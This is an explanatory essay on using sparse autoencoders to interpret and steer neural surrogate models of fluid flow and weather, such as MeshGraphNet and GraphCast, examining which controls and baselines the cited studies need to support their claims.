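# Sparse Features in Learned Surrogate Models: When Steering Is Evidence of Understanding

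## Surrogate models, sparse features and steering

A surrogate model is a neural network trained to reproduce a physical record or the output of a slower simulator. Engineers use surrogates for fluid flow and forecasters use them for weather, because a trained network finishes in seconds a calculation that takes a numerical solver minutes or hours. Inside the network are long vectors of unlabeled numbers. In 2025 several groups began to study these vectors with sparse autoencoders, a tool from research on language models, and to change forecasts by changing the features they found. For example, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) reports a feature that is active on hurricanes, and turning it up made the predicted hurricane stronger. Whether this shows that the network understands hurricanes depends on exactly what the researchers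 changed and on what else could have had the same effect.

Water flowing past a round cylinder is the standard small test case. At moderate speeds the wake stays unsteady, with vortices breaking away from alternate sides of the cylinder and drifting downstream in two staggered rows. Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, used a commercial solver, COMSOL, to simulate 1,200 such flows. Each simulation runs for 600 steps of 0.01 seconds on a two-dimensional mesh of about 1,900 nodes. COMSOL is the reference simulator here, meaning the solver that the surrogate imitates and that anyone can run again to check it. COMSOL took 820 milliseconds per step. The surrogate, MeshGraphNet, took 168 milliseconds on the same workstation, which is about five times faster, and 23 on a graphics processor, which is about 35 times faster, so much of the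 larger speed-up comes from the hardware.

A surrogate forecasts far ahead by rollout, in which it repeatedly takes its own prediction as its next input, so small errors accumulate. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, describe a failure they call phase drift. The predicted vortices have the right shape and pattern but gradually fall out of step with the real ones. In the flow they studied, one shedding cycle lasts roughly 24 steps, so a lag of 12 steps puts a vortex on the wrong side of the wake. An operator who wants to match live sensor readings cannot use such a forecast, however plausible it looks.

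Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it changes the weights, so someone has to validate the whole model again, and the next drift may need a different correction. Large models also take too much computing to retrain routinely. The weather surrogate GraphCast, for example, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's specialised processors. Researchers are therefore interested in finding what has gone wrong inside a trained network and correcting it there without changing the weights.

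### Inside the surrogate

MeshGraphNet works in three stages. In the first, *encode*, each mesh node starts with the local velocity and a code for whether the node lies in the fluid, on a wall, or at an inlet or outlet. Each edge starts with the distance and direction between its two ends. Small networks turn the inputs at each node and edge into a vector of 128 numbers. The vector at node i is called its embedding and written hᵢ, and the vector on the edge between nodes i and j is written eᵢⱼ.

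In the second stage, *process*, neighbouring nodes exchange information. One round consists of two updates:

eᵢⱼ ← eᵢⱼ + F(eᵢⱼ, hᵢ, hⱼ)

hᵢ ← hᵢ + G(hᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

F and G are small networks with separate weights in every round, and the sum runs over the neighbours of node i. Each round extends an embedding's reach by one edge, so after nine rounds it carries information from up to nine edges away. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, report nine rounds for the surrogate they examined. They attribute this setting to the original MeshGraphNet, although Pfaff and colleagues settled on 15.

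In the third stage, *decode*, another small network computes the change in velocity at each node from that node's final embedding alone. Altering the final embedding at one node therefore changes the next-step velocity only at that node. The alteration reaches the rest of the flow only if the model takes the changed prediction as its next input.

GraphCast is one of two larger surrogates that recur in this literature. It has the same three stages and 36.7 million parameters. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on 39 years of reconstructed global weather from the ERA5 archive. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Repeating this step 40 times produces a ten-day forecast.

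Walrus is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, trained on many physical systems at once. Its training data come from The Well, a collection of 16 kinds of simulation. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) describes them as ranging from shear flow and convection to supernovae and reacting chemicals.

### Sparse features and principal components

A single number in an embedding rarely stands for a single thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens in language models because a network with more things to represent than neurons spreads each thing over many neurons, so any one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with most of the weights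 at zero.

Its encoder computes the weights z from the embedding h, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the embedding from the weights:

z = ReLU((h − b)E + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The matrix E and the constant vectors b and c are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation, the weight zₖ that it receives at each place and time. Hu and Liu used 1,024 directions for embeddings of 128 numbers.

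Nothing in these two formulas makes the weights sparse. One way to get sparsity is to charge for weight during training, with what is known as an L1 penalty. The SAE then minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where λ sets the price. A high λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, and a low λ the reverse. The penalty only works if every direction has a fixed length, and Hu and Liu rescale each dₖ to length 1 after every training step. Without that rule one could halve all the activations and double all the directions: the reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would drop by half. Even with the rule, the penalty distorts a little. If a direction fits an embedding exactly with weight 5, the best weight under the penalty is the z that minimises (5 − z)² + λz, which is 5 − λ/2.

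TopK, the other method, replaces the penalty with a rule that the encoder keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero. MacMillan and Ouellette used it on GraphCast, again with directions of length 1. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active for each embedding of 512 numbers. TopK does not shrink the weights it keeps, but it applies the same limit to a calm patch of ocean as to the eye of a hurricane.

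The degree of sparsity varies considerably in practice. Hu and colleagues report that in the cylinder-flow SAE, with λ = 0.0003, about 87.6% of activations are zero at any time step. On average, about 127 features per node remain active, roughly as many as the numbers in the embedding they replace.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older way to find directions in a set of vectors, and the natural alternative. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the previous ones. Embeddings of 128 numbers yield at most 128 components, and nearly every component has a non-zero score at nearly every node.

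A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows the difference. Of its four mesh nodes, two are in calm water, one is at a wall and one is inside a vortex. Being at a wall moves a node's embedding five units along d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and being in a vortex moves it five units along d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8).

| Node | Embedding | Wall feature | Vortex feature | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
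| Calm water (two nodes) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Wall | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Vortex | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | −3 | 2 |

The average embedding is (0, 2). The variance is 4.5 in the first number and 4 in the second, and the two do not vary together, so the principal components are the two axes. The dictionary and PCA both rebuild all four embeddings exactly, but they differ when somebody edits one entry. Raising the vortex feature by 1 moves an embedding along d₂ and leaves the wall feature unchanged. Raising the first component by 1 moves it by (1, 0), which adds 0.83 of wall and removes 0.83 of vortex. The second component has the same score at the wall and in the vortex, so it cannot separate them. The dictionary can also add a third direction, say (0, −1) for the inlet, whereas PCA can have only two components in two dimensions.

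The example is built to favour the dictionary, since it assumes that wall and vortex each have their own direction. If the surrogate's decoder responded only to the difference between the two, the first principal component would be a better direction to steer along. Which case holds in a real surrogate has to be tested, and good reconstruction is not enough to establish it.

### Steering

Steering means editing an internal activation of a frozen model (one whose trained weights stay fixed) while it runs, to change its output. The simplest form adds a vector δ to an embedding h, giving h′ = h + δ, and the rest of the computation proceeds as usual. Steering methods differ in where δ comes from.

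Fear and colleagues steer Walrus without a dictionary. They run it on simulations with and without vortices, average its activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations of a new run and rescale the result to the activations' original length.

MacMillan and Ouellette start from an SAE feature and multiply its activation by 1 + γ. An SAE never rebuilds an embedding perfectly, so they also add back the part that it missed. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels, and the edit reduces to

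h′ = h + γzₖdₖ

The product contains the activation zₖ, so the edit is zero at any node where the feature is inactive. Scaling can amplify a storm that the feature already marks, but it does not directly change a calm stretch of sea. Adding a fixed multiple of a direction changes every node, whether or not the feature is active there. Hu and colleagues let the edit vary from step to step, because correcting a vortex that arrives late means shifting it in time rather than strengthening it.

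The effect of an edit depends on where it is made as well as on the vector. In GraphCast, the edit is made at the eighth of 16 message-passing rounds, which leaves eight rounds for the network to spread, amplify or compensate for it within a single step. In the cylinder-flow work, the edit is made after the last round, leaving only the node-by-node decoder.

### Four claims about a feature

Suppose a feature is active on the vortices behind the cylinder, and steering it changes the forecast. People may then mean any of four things when they say that the surrogate has a vortex feature:

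1. *Marking*: the feature is active where and when vortices occur.
2. *Use*: the forecast depends on the feature's activation, over the range of values it takes when nobody is interfering.
3. *Selectivity*: changing the feature changes the vortices, and whatever physics ties to them, and nothing else.
4. *Physical correctness*: the changed forecast is one that the reference simulator, or nature, would produce after the corresponding change in the flow.

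Even determining what a feature marks can be difficult. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that a "hurricane" feature merely responds to vorticity, the local rate of spin, above some threshold at middle latitudes. It would then coincide with hurricanes most of the time without representing anything deeper about them. The cylinder case has a similar problem, because vorticity is also high in the thin sheared layer along a wall, where there is no vortex.

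Even together, accurate marking and a steering effect don't establish a vortex mechanism. If the decoder in the two-number example responds only to the second number, the vortex feature still marks the vortex perfectly, and raising it by 1 still changes the forecast. But raising the wall feature by 1 at the same node changes the forecast by the same amount, because both directions have 0.8 as their second entry. An experimenter who steered only the vortex feature would miss this. Large edits are also a problem, because pushing a feature far outside its usual range can change the output even if its ordinary variation never did, which is why the definition of use mentions that range.

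Testing for selectivity requires deciding beforehand what counts as "nothing else". A stronger vortex has lower pressure at its core, so a steered forecast that strengthened the vortex without changing the pressure there would be wrong. The speed at the inlet, however, should not change.

Whether the steered output is physically correct is a separate question. When steering makes Walrus produce a vortex in a smooth flow, Fear and colleagues leave open whether the model has applied a valid disturbance and simulated its natural growth, followed altered but self-consistent physics, or only changed the output to look like a vortex. For the cylinder, one could simulate a comparable disturbance in COMSOL and compare the results. For a hurricane, there is no record of the same storm with one feature turned up, so the output has to be checked against a numerical weather model or known physical laws.

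Diagnosis and control need different parts of this list. An engineer who asks why the vortices arrive late needs marking, which identifies what the feature is about, and use, which allows a fault in the feature to explain a fault in the forecast. Marking alone is enough for an alarm that goes off in conditions where the surrogate has failed before, but not to explain the failure. A diagnostic edit doesn't have to produce a realistic flow, because even a spoiled forecast can show that the forecast depends on the feature. But an edit that disturbs everything at once gives little reason to blame one feature over another.

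Control requires an edit that moves the output reliably, selectively and in a physically correct way. It does not require marking, so a direction that nobody can name would serve if it brought the vortices forward by eight steps and left the rest of the flow intact. Successful control is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Hu and colleagues tune their edit numerically to bring the steered flow as close as possible to a chosen target, and tuning with enough freedom may bring it closer even along directions that represent nothing in particular.

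## Whether the dictionary describes the surrogate or only its data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns features from any set of vectors that has some structure, whether or not a network has learned anything. Weather data has daily, yearly and geographic patterns before any surrogate processes it. If the network preserves these patterns, the SAE will find them, and a researcher who maps the features will recognise them. A recognisable feature can therefore come from the surrogate's training, the data, or the SAE's sparsity constraint.

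Two controls help show whether the dictionary describes the surrogate or only its data. The first is to train a new SAE on the embeddings of a surrogate with random weights. The second is to keep the trained surrogate but replace the dictionary's directions with random ones.

### An untrained GraphCast

A network with random weights still computes a definite function of its input, and its embeddings change when the input changes from day to night. MacMillan and Ouellette used this fact to check their GraphCast features. They gave GraphCast random weights, recorded its embeddings and trained an SAE on them.

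In the trained GraphCast, the average activity of the features peaks at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day and half-year peaks arise because the planet has two sides and two hemispheres. For example, a feature that marks polar winds may be strong in the northern winter and again six months later in the southern winter. The SAE from the random GraphCast also has daily and seasonal peaks, so these peaks are not evidence that GraphCast learned anything about days or seasons.

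MacMillan and Ouellette also mapped the 20 most active features of each dictionary and compared them by eye. The features from the trained network look much more like weather, while those from the random network mostly mark particular regions of the globe. This is evidence that training changed what the SAE finds, and neither of the cylinder-flow studies reports an equivalent. But 20 features are a small sample, and nobody scored them. MacMillan and Ouellette do score how well a single feature detects tropical cyclones, but only for the trained network. Running the same test on the random dictionary would require no new labels. The result is hard to predict, because an untrained network's embeddings still contain the wind and pressure in scrambled form, and a cyclone is extreme in both.

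The missing comparison matters even more for sea ice. Feature 1710 tracks the extent of Arctic ice, and feature 1437 tracks that of Antarctic ice. Ice extent is not one of GraphCast's variables, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers it, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. The random network has features with a yearly cycle and features tied to a region, and any feature that is active over a polar ocean in the cold months will follow the ice record to some degree. If a search of the random network's dictionary found a feature that matched the ice record nearly as well, the correlation would be weak evidence that GraphCast infers ice extent.

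### Features that follow the mesh

Some features describe GraphCast but have little to do with the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call them grid-locked because their average activation traces the mesh on which GraphCast passes messages.

The mesh begins as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, produces 40,962 nodes, and GraphCast keeps the edges from every stage. A node from the last split therefore has six neighbours, all roughly a hundred kilometres away. A node from the first split has six neighbours at each of six stages, 36 in total, and some are thousands of kilometres away. Each update sums the messages from all neighbours, so these two nodes receive very different inputs even in identical weather. The SAE treats all nodes alike, and it can lower its reconstruction error by learning a separate direction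 for this difference.

MacMillan and Ouellette regard these features as undesirable for interpretation. They leave open whether the features also harm the forecast, since some difference between nodes with and without long-range edges is to be expected. A GraphCast with random weights would probably produce such features too, because it has the same mesh. A simple check would be to average each feature over many dates and compare nodes from different splits. A feature that marks real weather should not be consistently stronger at a node from an early split than at neighboring nodes.

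The cylinder-flow surrogate has a similar problem with its inputs, because a feature that marks the wall may only be repeating the node's input label.

### Random directions in the dictionary

Both kinds of control have already been run on language models, and the results suggest that an SAE may score well without a trained network or a trained dictionary. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) cites two such studies. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on randomly initialised transformers scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with a frozen random dictionary nearly matched trained SAEs on common measures of interpretability.

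Benson and colleagues then ran the random-dictionary control on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models of the land surface that are not surrogates for a simulator. Each model condenses a year of satellite images into one vector for each ten-metre pixel, with 64 numbers in AlphaEarth and 128 in Tessera. The main SAEs have 1,024 directions, of which 16 on average are active at a pixel. For the control, Benson and colleagues froze 1,024 random directions of length 1 and trained only the encoder, which still learns which directions to use and with what weights. Both the main SAEs and the control use embeddings from the trained models, so the control tests what the dictionary has learned, not what AlphaEarth or Tessera has learned.

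One of their measures is how specific a feature is. For each feature and each land-cover class, such as water or cropland, they calculated the probability that the feature is more active on a random pixel of that class than on a random pixel outside it. Chance gives 0.5. They call a feature aligned with the class if the probability is at least 0.65, or at most 0.35, in which case the feature marks the class by staying low. They sorted the classes into 20 groups. A single number in the AlphaEarth embedding is aligned with a median of 12 groups, which is the mixing that SAEs are meant to undo. Of the trained SAE's usable features, 88% are aligned with at most one group, compared with 89% when the directions are random.

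The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of a class's pixels and nowhere else. A random pixel of the class then wins the comparison with probability p and ties otherwise, and a tie counts as half:

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

This reaches 0.65 only when p is 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels, so most features cannot be aligned with anything. Of the trained features, 80% are aligned with no group and only 8% with exactly one. A feature scores better on this measure when it is rarely active. The random dictionary has more aligned features than the trained one, 234 against 136.

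The spatial scale of the features gives the same result. The activation of a typical trained feature stays correlated over 20 to 33 kilometres, compared with 1,240 kilometres for a single number in the raw embedding. When the dictionary uses random directions instead of trained ones, the distance is 23 kilometres. The sparse code therefore produces fine, local-looking maps even when the dictionary is untrained.

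Trained SAEs do reconstruct the data better than random dictionaries. With 16 active features, the trained SAE leaves 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary. For Tessera, the figures are 8.4% and 47%. The random dictionary still explains more of AlphaEarth's variance than the first 16 principal components do (78% compared with 70%), because the encoder can select a different 16 directions at every pixel, while PCA has to use the same ones everywhere. The trained dictionaries also do slightly better on two further measures of interpretability.

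A practical benefit can also remain without the learned dictionary. Benson and colleagues used distances between sparse codes to predict where a model of forest canopy height would make errors in a new region, and this worked better than using distances between raw embeddings. A random sparse code with no training gave the same improvement on AlphaEarth and about a third of the improvement on Tessera.

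The argument about rarely active features carries over from land pixels to fluid flow, though the exact numbers will not. It weakens two comparisons in the surrogate literature. Hu and colleagues take the separate locations of three example features as confirmation that their dictionary disentangles different physical phenomena. MacMillan and Ouellette compare their cyclone feature with GraphCast's single neurons, which barely detect cyclones. But because the feature is sparse and the neurons are dense, the gap combines the benefits of a learned direction and of sparsity. Adding a frozen random dictionary of the same size to the comparison would separate these two benefits.

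### How sparse the codes are

If sparsity alone has such effects, it matters how sparse the code is. Hu and colleagues describe their cylinder-flow code as extremely sparse, but the number of features active at a node is about the same as the number of dimensions in the embedding.

| Embeddings | Numbers in each | Features | Active at one place | Zeros | Active features per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
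| Cylinder flow | 128 | 1,024 | about 127 | 87.6% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 512 | 4,096 | at most 32 | at least 99.2% | 0.06 |
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 1,024 | 16 on average | 98.4% | 0.25 |
| Tessera | 128 | 1,024 | 16 on average | 98.4% | 0.13 |

The share of zeros is a poor measure because it depends on the size of the dictionary. Adding 1,024 directions that are never active to the cylinder-flow dictionary would raise the share from 87.6% to 93.8% without changing the code. The last column is more informative because it compares the length of the description with the length of the thing described.

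At a ratio near 1, good reconstruction proves little. PCA with 127 components would lose only the one direction in which the embeddings vary least. Even random directions would be enough in principle. If 1,024 of them are drawn in 128 dimensions, every half of the space almost certainly contains at least one. Carathéodory's theorem then implies that every embedding is exactly a sum of at most 128 of them with positive weights. An SAE's encoder is too simple to find those weights reliably, so a random dictionary would do worse in practice, but a trained dictionary still doesn't have to capture much about the embeddings to reconstruct them.

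With 32 active features for 512 numbers, there is no such guarantee. If a dictionary accurately reconstructs GraphCast's embeddings within that limit, the embeddings must have a structure that the dictionary fits. But MacMillan and Ouellette tried limits from 16 to 256 and found that the reconstruction error rises steadily as the limit falls. The part of the embeddings that the 32 features miss may also contain information about the weather, which no feature map will show.

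In defence of the cylinder-flow dictionary, its 127 active features share the variation over time very unevenly. Hu and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.863, where 0 means an equal spread and 1 means that a single feature has all the variation. A small group of features therefore accounts for most of the oscillation, which suits a method that looks for oscillations to shift. PCA also concentrates variance in a few components, by construction, and Hu and colleagues give no corresponding figure for it. The concentration may be what matters for steering the wake, but the code is hardly sparse as a description of what the surrogate represents at one node.

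### Training the dictionary again

Reconstruction alone does not determine a dictionary. In the earlier example with a wall and a vortex, any two non-parallel directions can rebuild all four embeddings if the weights can be positive or negative. Only the preference for zero weights singles out d₁ and d₂. The weaker that preference is in practice, the more easily SAEs that start from different random weights can end with different directions.

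Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, ran this test on physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and returns the solution of an equation at that point. It is trained with a penalty for violating the equation and has no simulator to imitate, so it is not strictly a surrogate. Patil and colleagues trained three networks for each of six equations, including heat flow, shock formation and a travelling wave, and three SAEs for each network, for a total of 54 SAEs. Every dictionary has 512 directions for a hidden state of 128 numbers, and 77 to 141 features are active on average, similar to the cylinder-flow code.

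Patil and colleagues compared two dictionaries from the same network by pairing their directions one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity. The mean similarity was 0.353, an angle of about 69 degrees, whereas identical dictionaries would score 1. Only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Chance could account for most of the mean similarity, because two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.09 in size, and the closest of 512 random candidates reaches about 0.26. They give no such baseline, but they accept that the directions are not reproducible and add that even the features best aligned with a given physical quantity change from one run to the next.

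They claim that the place where a feature has its effect is stable. They removed one feature at a time from the hidden state, h′ = h − αzₖdₖ, and measured how much of the domain contained 80% of the resulting change in the solution. The average was 32% of the domain for SAE features and 59% for principal components. They conclude that this concentration is a property of the network and not of any particular dictionary.

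The set-up of the experiment does not support that conclusion. Patil and colleagues intervene at the last hidden layer, and the network's output is a linear function of that layer, with a matrix W. Removing a feature therefore changes the solution by exactly

Δu = αzₖ(Wdₖ)

The factor Wdₖ is the same everywhere, so the map of the effect is the map of the activation multiplied by a constant. A feature that is active in a small area therefore has its effect in that area, while a principal component has a non-zero score almost everywhere, so its effect cannot be as concentrated. Any sparse code would have this advantage. A plain sparse dictionary whose weights may be negative averages 34% and is more concentrated than the SAE on three of the six equations. The same limit applies to the immediate effect of scaling a feature in the cylinder-flow surrogate, whose decoder works node by node.

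The same paper also makes a fairer comparison, between the feature that best matches a physical quantity and ten others from the same dictionary with similar average activation. Patil and colleagues define the difference so that a negative value favours the matching feature. Their results are negative for two equations, heat and Schrödinger, and positive for four, yet they count the four positive results as successes. Either a sign is wrong or the control features did better for most of the equations. They also measured stability across separately trained networks, but they do not report how the effect varies among the three dictionaries of a single network, which is the comparison needed to support their claim.

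Patil and colleagues' most striking correlation comes from the harder travelling-wave problem. The network fails there, with an error of 95%, but one feature correlates at 0.951 with x − 30t, the quantity that stays constant as one moves along with the wave. They infer that the network has encoded the equation's basic invariant without solving the equation. But x and t are the network's inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, the correlation between x − 30t and t alone has an absolute value of 0.998, so a feature that only tracks time would score just as well. Their significance test shuffles the values of the physical quantity over the domain, and almost any smooth activation pattern will correlate better with the real values than with shuffled ones. An untrained network with the same inputs also produces smooth patterns, so training a dictionary on one would show whether 0.951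 is remarkable.

Nobody has published a comparable test of repeated training for the GraphCast or cylinder-flow dictionaries. But MacMillan and Ouellette searched dictionaries of several sizes for a cyclone feature, and found the best ones in the dictionaries with 2,048 and 4,096 directions. They suggest that larger dictionaries split cyclones into separate features for different regions. If so, the number of cyclone features GraphCast appears to have may depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. This hardly matters for control, but it makes it harder to say that a particular direction is the network's own representation of a cyclone.

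### Features inherited from the data

The SAE's training data can also limit what we can conclude from its features. Hu and Liu trained their SAE on embeddings from the test simulations, which were set aside for evaluating the surrogate, although the dataset also has 1,000 training simulations they could have used. The SAE received no vortex labels, so it could not have learned the answers to their later vortex comparison. It probably didn't memorise individual nodes either, since it had only about 263,000 parameters to fit roughly 114 million embeddings, if they used all 100 test simulations. But it is unknown whether the features generalise to flows outside the SAE's training data, such as flow around a cylinder of a different size.

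Other studies separated their training and test data to different degrees. MacMillan and Ouellette trained on weather from 1979 to 2019 and tested their extreme-weather features on 2019 to 2021, so the overlap is at most a year. Patil and colleagues held back a random fifth of the points in each solution. Almost every held-back point has training points right beside it, so this tests interpolation.

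A surrogate may use a feature even if that feature comes largely from the data, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. The daily cycle is present in the weather, for example, and a forecast that ignored it would be bad. GraphCast may carry such a pattern almost unchanged from its input to its eighth round because the later rounds depend on it. Conversely, a feature that appears only after training may have no influence on the forecast. Comparison with a random network can show whether a feature required training, but not whether the trained network relies on it.

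To find out whether the surrogate uses a feature, we can edit the feature within its usual range and compare the effect with that of equally large edits in other directions. MacMillan and Ouellette edited their cyclone feature, but for sea ice they reported only a correlation. If turning down the sea ice feature, 1710, in winter warmed the predicted air over the Arctic Ocean, as open water would, and comparable edits did not, GraphCast would be using the feature much as a forecaster uses an ice chart. This would be true even if an untrained network had a similar-looking feature.

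## Locating a feature in space and the baselines it must beat

A feature that marks vortices should be active on vortices. Anyone with the velocity field can check this for the cylinder wake, as Hu and Liu did with a ranking test. They selected the mesh nodes where their sparse autoencoder (SAE) was most active, then counted how many lay in the tenth of the mesh with the highest vorticity. In the best version of the test, 70% did, compared with 10% for nodes picked at random. But ranking the nodes by the length of their raw embeddings, without using the SAE, gave 64%.

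### From features to mesh nodes

The test starts by choosing features, because many of the 1,024 carry little information. Hu and Liu score each feature in three ways over M samples, where a sample is one node at one time:

variance = (1/M) Σ (z − z̄)²

mean absolute activation = (1/M) Σ |z|

entropy = −Σ p_b log p_b

Here z̄ is the feature's average activation, and p_b is the share of samples whose activation falls in bin b of a histogram. Activations are never negative here, so the mean absolute activation is simply the average. The three scores can favour very different features. In this made-up example, each distinct value has its own bin and each score has a different winner:

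| Made-up feature | Variance | Mean absolute | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at a tenth of the nodes, 0 elsewhere | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 at every node | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 at half of the nodes, 0 elsewhere | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Hu and Liu keep the K features with the highest scores. They can pool all time steps to get one fixed set, or score each step separately to get a set that changes. For one test flow with K = 50, the overlap between the two sets rose and fell with the vortex shedding. The overlap was lowest when features were scored by entropy, which they take as a sign that entropy picks up short-lived, fine-scale structures. Entropy may also give high scores to faint features, like the third in the table, whose rank very small changes could alter.

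At each node i, they then add up the activations of the selected features:

aᵢ = Σ zₖ, summed over the K selected features

The η nodes with the highest totals count as the SAE's selection. Because each total sums over a group of features, the test scores those features together. It cannot show that any of them is a vortex feature in the usual sense of a single feature that marks vortices.

The yardstick is vorticity. If u is the speed along the channel and v the speed across it, then

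ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

which is twice the rate at which a tiny paddle wheel would turn if the water carried it along. At each time step, Hu and Liu treat the 10% of nodes with the highest vorticity as the correct answer. They presumably ignore the sign, since the two rows of vortices spin in opposite directions, but the reference for their calculation is missing from the paper.

Precision is the share of selected nodes that lie in this mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the selection covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Jaccard is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. The results, averaged over time, are:

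| Method | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, features chosen by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| SAE, features chosen by mean absolute activation | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| SAE, features chosen by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Embedding norm | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Random nodes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

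### How large the lead is

Hu and Liu do not give K or η for this comparison, but we can calculate the ratio of η to the mask size from the table. Precision is hits divided by η, and recall is hits divided by mask size, so the ratio is recall divided by precision. For the best SAE variants this is 0.52/0.70, or about 0.74, and the other rows agree to within rounding. Each method therefore selected about three quarters as many nodes as the mask contains. Even a perfect ranking would then have a recall of only about 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, so the recall of 0.52 should be compared with 0.75 rather than 1.

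On a mesh of 1,900 nodes, the mask has 190 nodes and each method selects about 142. The best SAE variants select about 99 nodes inside the mask, compared with 91 for the embedding norm, 81 for PCA and 14 for random selection. Since every method selects the same number of nodes, the four columns all follow from this count and are not four separate pieces of evidence.

In Hu and Liu's table, the entropy variant and the embedding norm, a baseline without an SAE, have the same values in all four columns. This contradicts their claim that even the entropy variant outperforms every such baseline. The other two variants do score higher, by 0.06 in precision, or eight or nine nodes out of 142. The embedding norm's improvement over chance is nine tenths of the best SAE's.

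Whether a lead of 0.06 is reliable depends on how much it varies from flow to flow, which Hu and Liu do not report. Averaging over many time steps adds limited information, because a simulation of 600 steps contains about 25 near-copies of the same shedding cycle if each cycle lasts about 24 steps. The 100 test simulations are much closer to independent samples, because the cylinder's size and position vary. One could calculate the difference between the SAE and the embedding norm in each simulation, then resample the simulations to get a confidence interval.

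### What each baseline rules out

Random selection has a precision of 0.10 because the mask contains 10% of the nodes. Beating this baseline rules out little more than a selection scattered evenly over the mesh, since any map concentrated near the cylinder would also beat it.

The embedding norm is a much harder baseline to beat, and comparing against it shows how much of the result needs a dictionary. In the earlier two-number example, the wall node has the embedding (3, 4) and the vortex node has (−3, 4). Both have length 5, and at each of them one feature has an activation of 5. Summing the activations therefore ranks the nodes exactly as length does, with wall and vortex tied and calm water last. The sum loses the dictionary's advantage, which was that it could tell wall from vortex. In a real embedding the two rankings differ somewhat, but both tend to put a node high when its embedding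 is large. Even a good dictionary would therefore be expected to score close to the norm, so this test is unlikely to reveal how good the dictionary is.

PCA is used here only to rank nodes, and later as a space to steer in. Hu and Liu rank each node by the length of its projection onto the top K/8 components, rounded down, which would be six components for K = 50. They divide by eight because the SAE has eight times as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. Beating this baseline rules out the explanation that the few directions of greatest variance are enough, but it does not rule out PCA in general. With all 128 components, the length of the projection is the distance between a node's embedding and the average embedding, which is closely related to the embedding norm. PCA's lower score may therefore come from the small number of components.

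Several other comparisons are missing:

- *Simple inputs.* One could rank the nodes by speed, by distance from the cylinder or by the label that identifies walls, inlet and outlet. If one of these reached 0.70, the SAE's score would show only that the embeddings retain information about the input.
- *A single neuron.* One of the embedding's 128 numbers, chosen by variance as the features are, might do as well as the sum of K features.
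- *A supervised probe.* A linear formula trained on labelled nodes from other simulations would show how well the embedding can locate high vorticity when the labels are available. If the probe reached 0.95, the selected features would be missing much of what the embedding contains. If it reached 0.72, they would be close to the limit.

The simple inputs matter most, because the SAE's highest-ranked nodes are outside the wake. In Hu and Liu's map of the variance-based ranking, the top 20 nodes lie on the cylinder. The top 85 extend to the inlet, the outlet and the walls, and the selection fills the wake only by the top 300. Hu and Liu interpret this order as the physical hierarchy of the flow. But the surrogate receives a label for every boundary node, so a ranking that put labelled nodes first and then moved outwards from the cylinder would look much the same.

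The same map gives a rough idea of where the hits are. If the table is based on this ranking, the mesh has 1,900 nodes and the top 85 all lie on boundaries, then at most 57 of the 142 selected nodes are in the open flow, so at least 42 of the 99 hits are on a boundary.

### High vorticity without a vortex

Hits on a boundary count as correct because the mask measures vorticity, which can be present without a vortex. For example, the flow with u = −2y and v = 0 and the flow with u = −y and v = x both have a vorticity of 2 everywhere. In the first, layers of water slide past each other in straight lines, while in the second, the only one we would call a vortex, the water turns like a record on a turntable.

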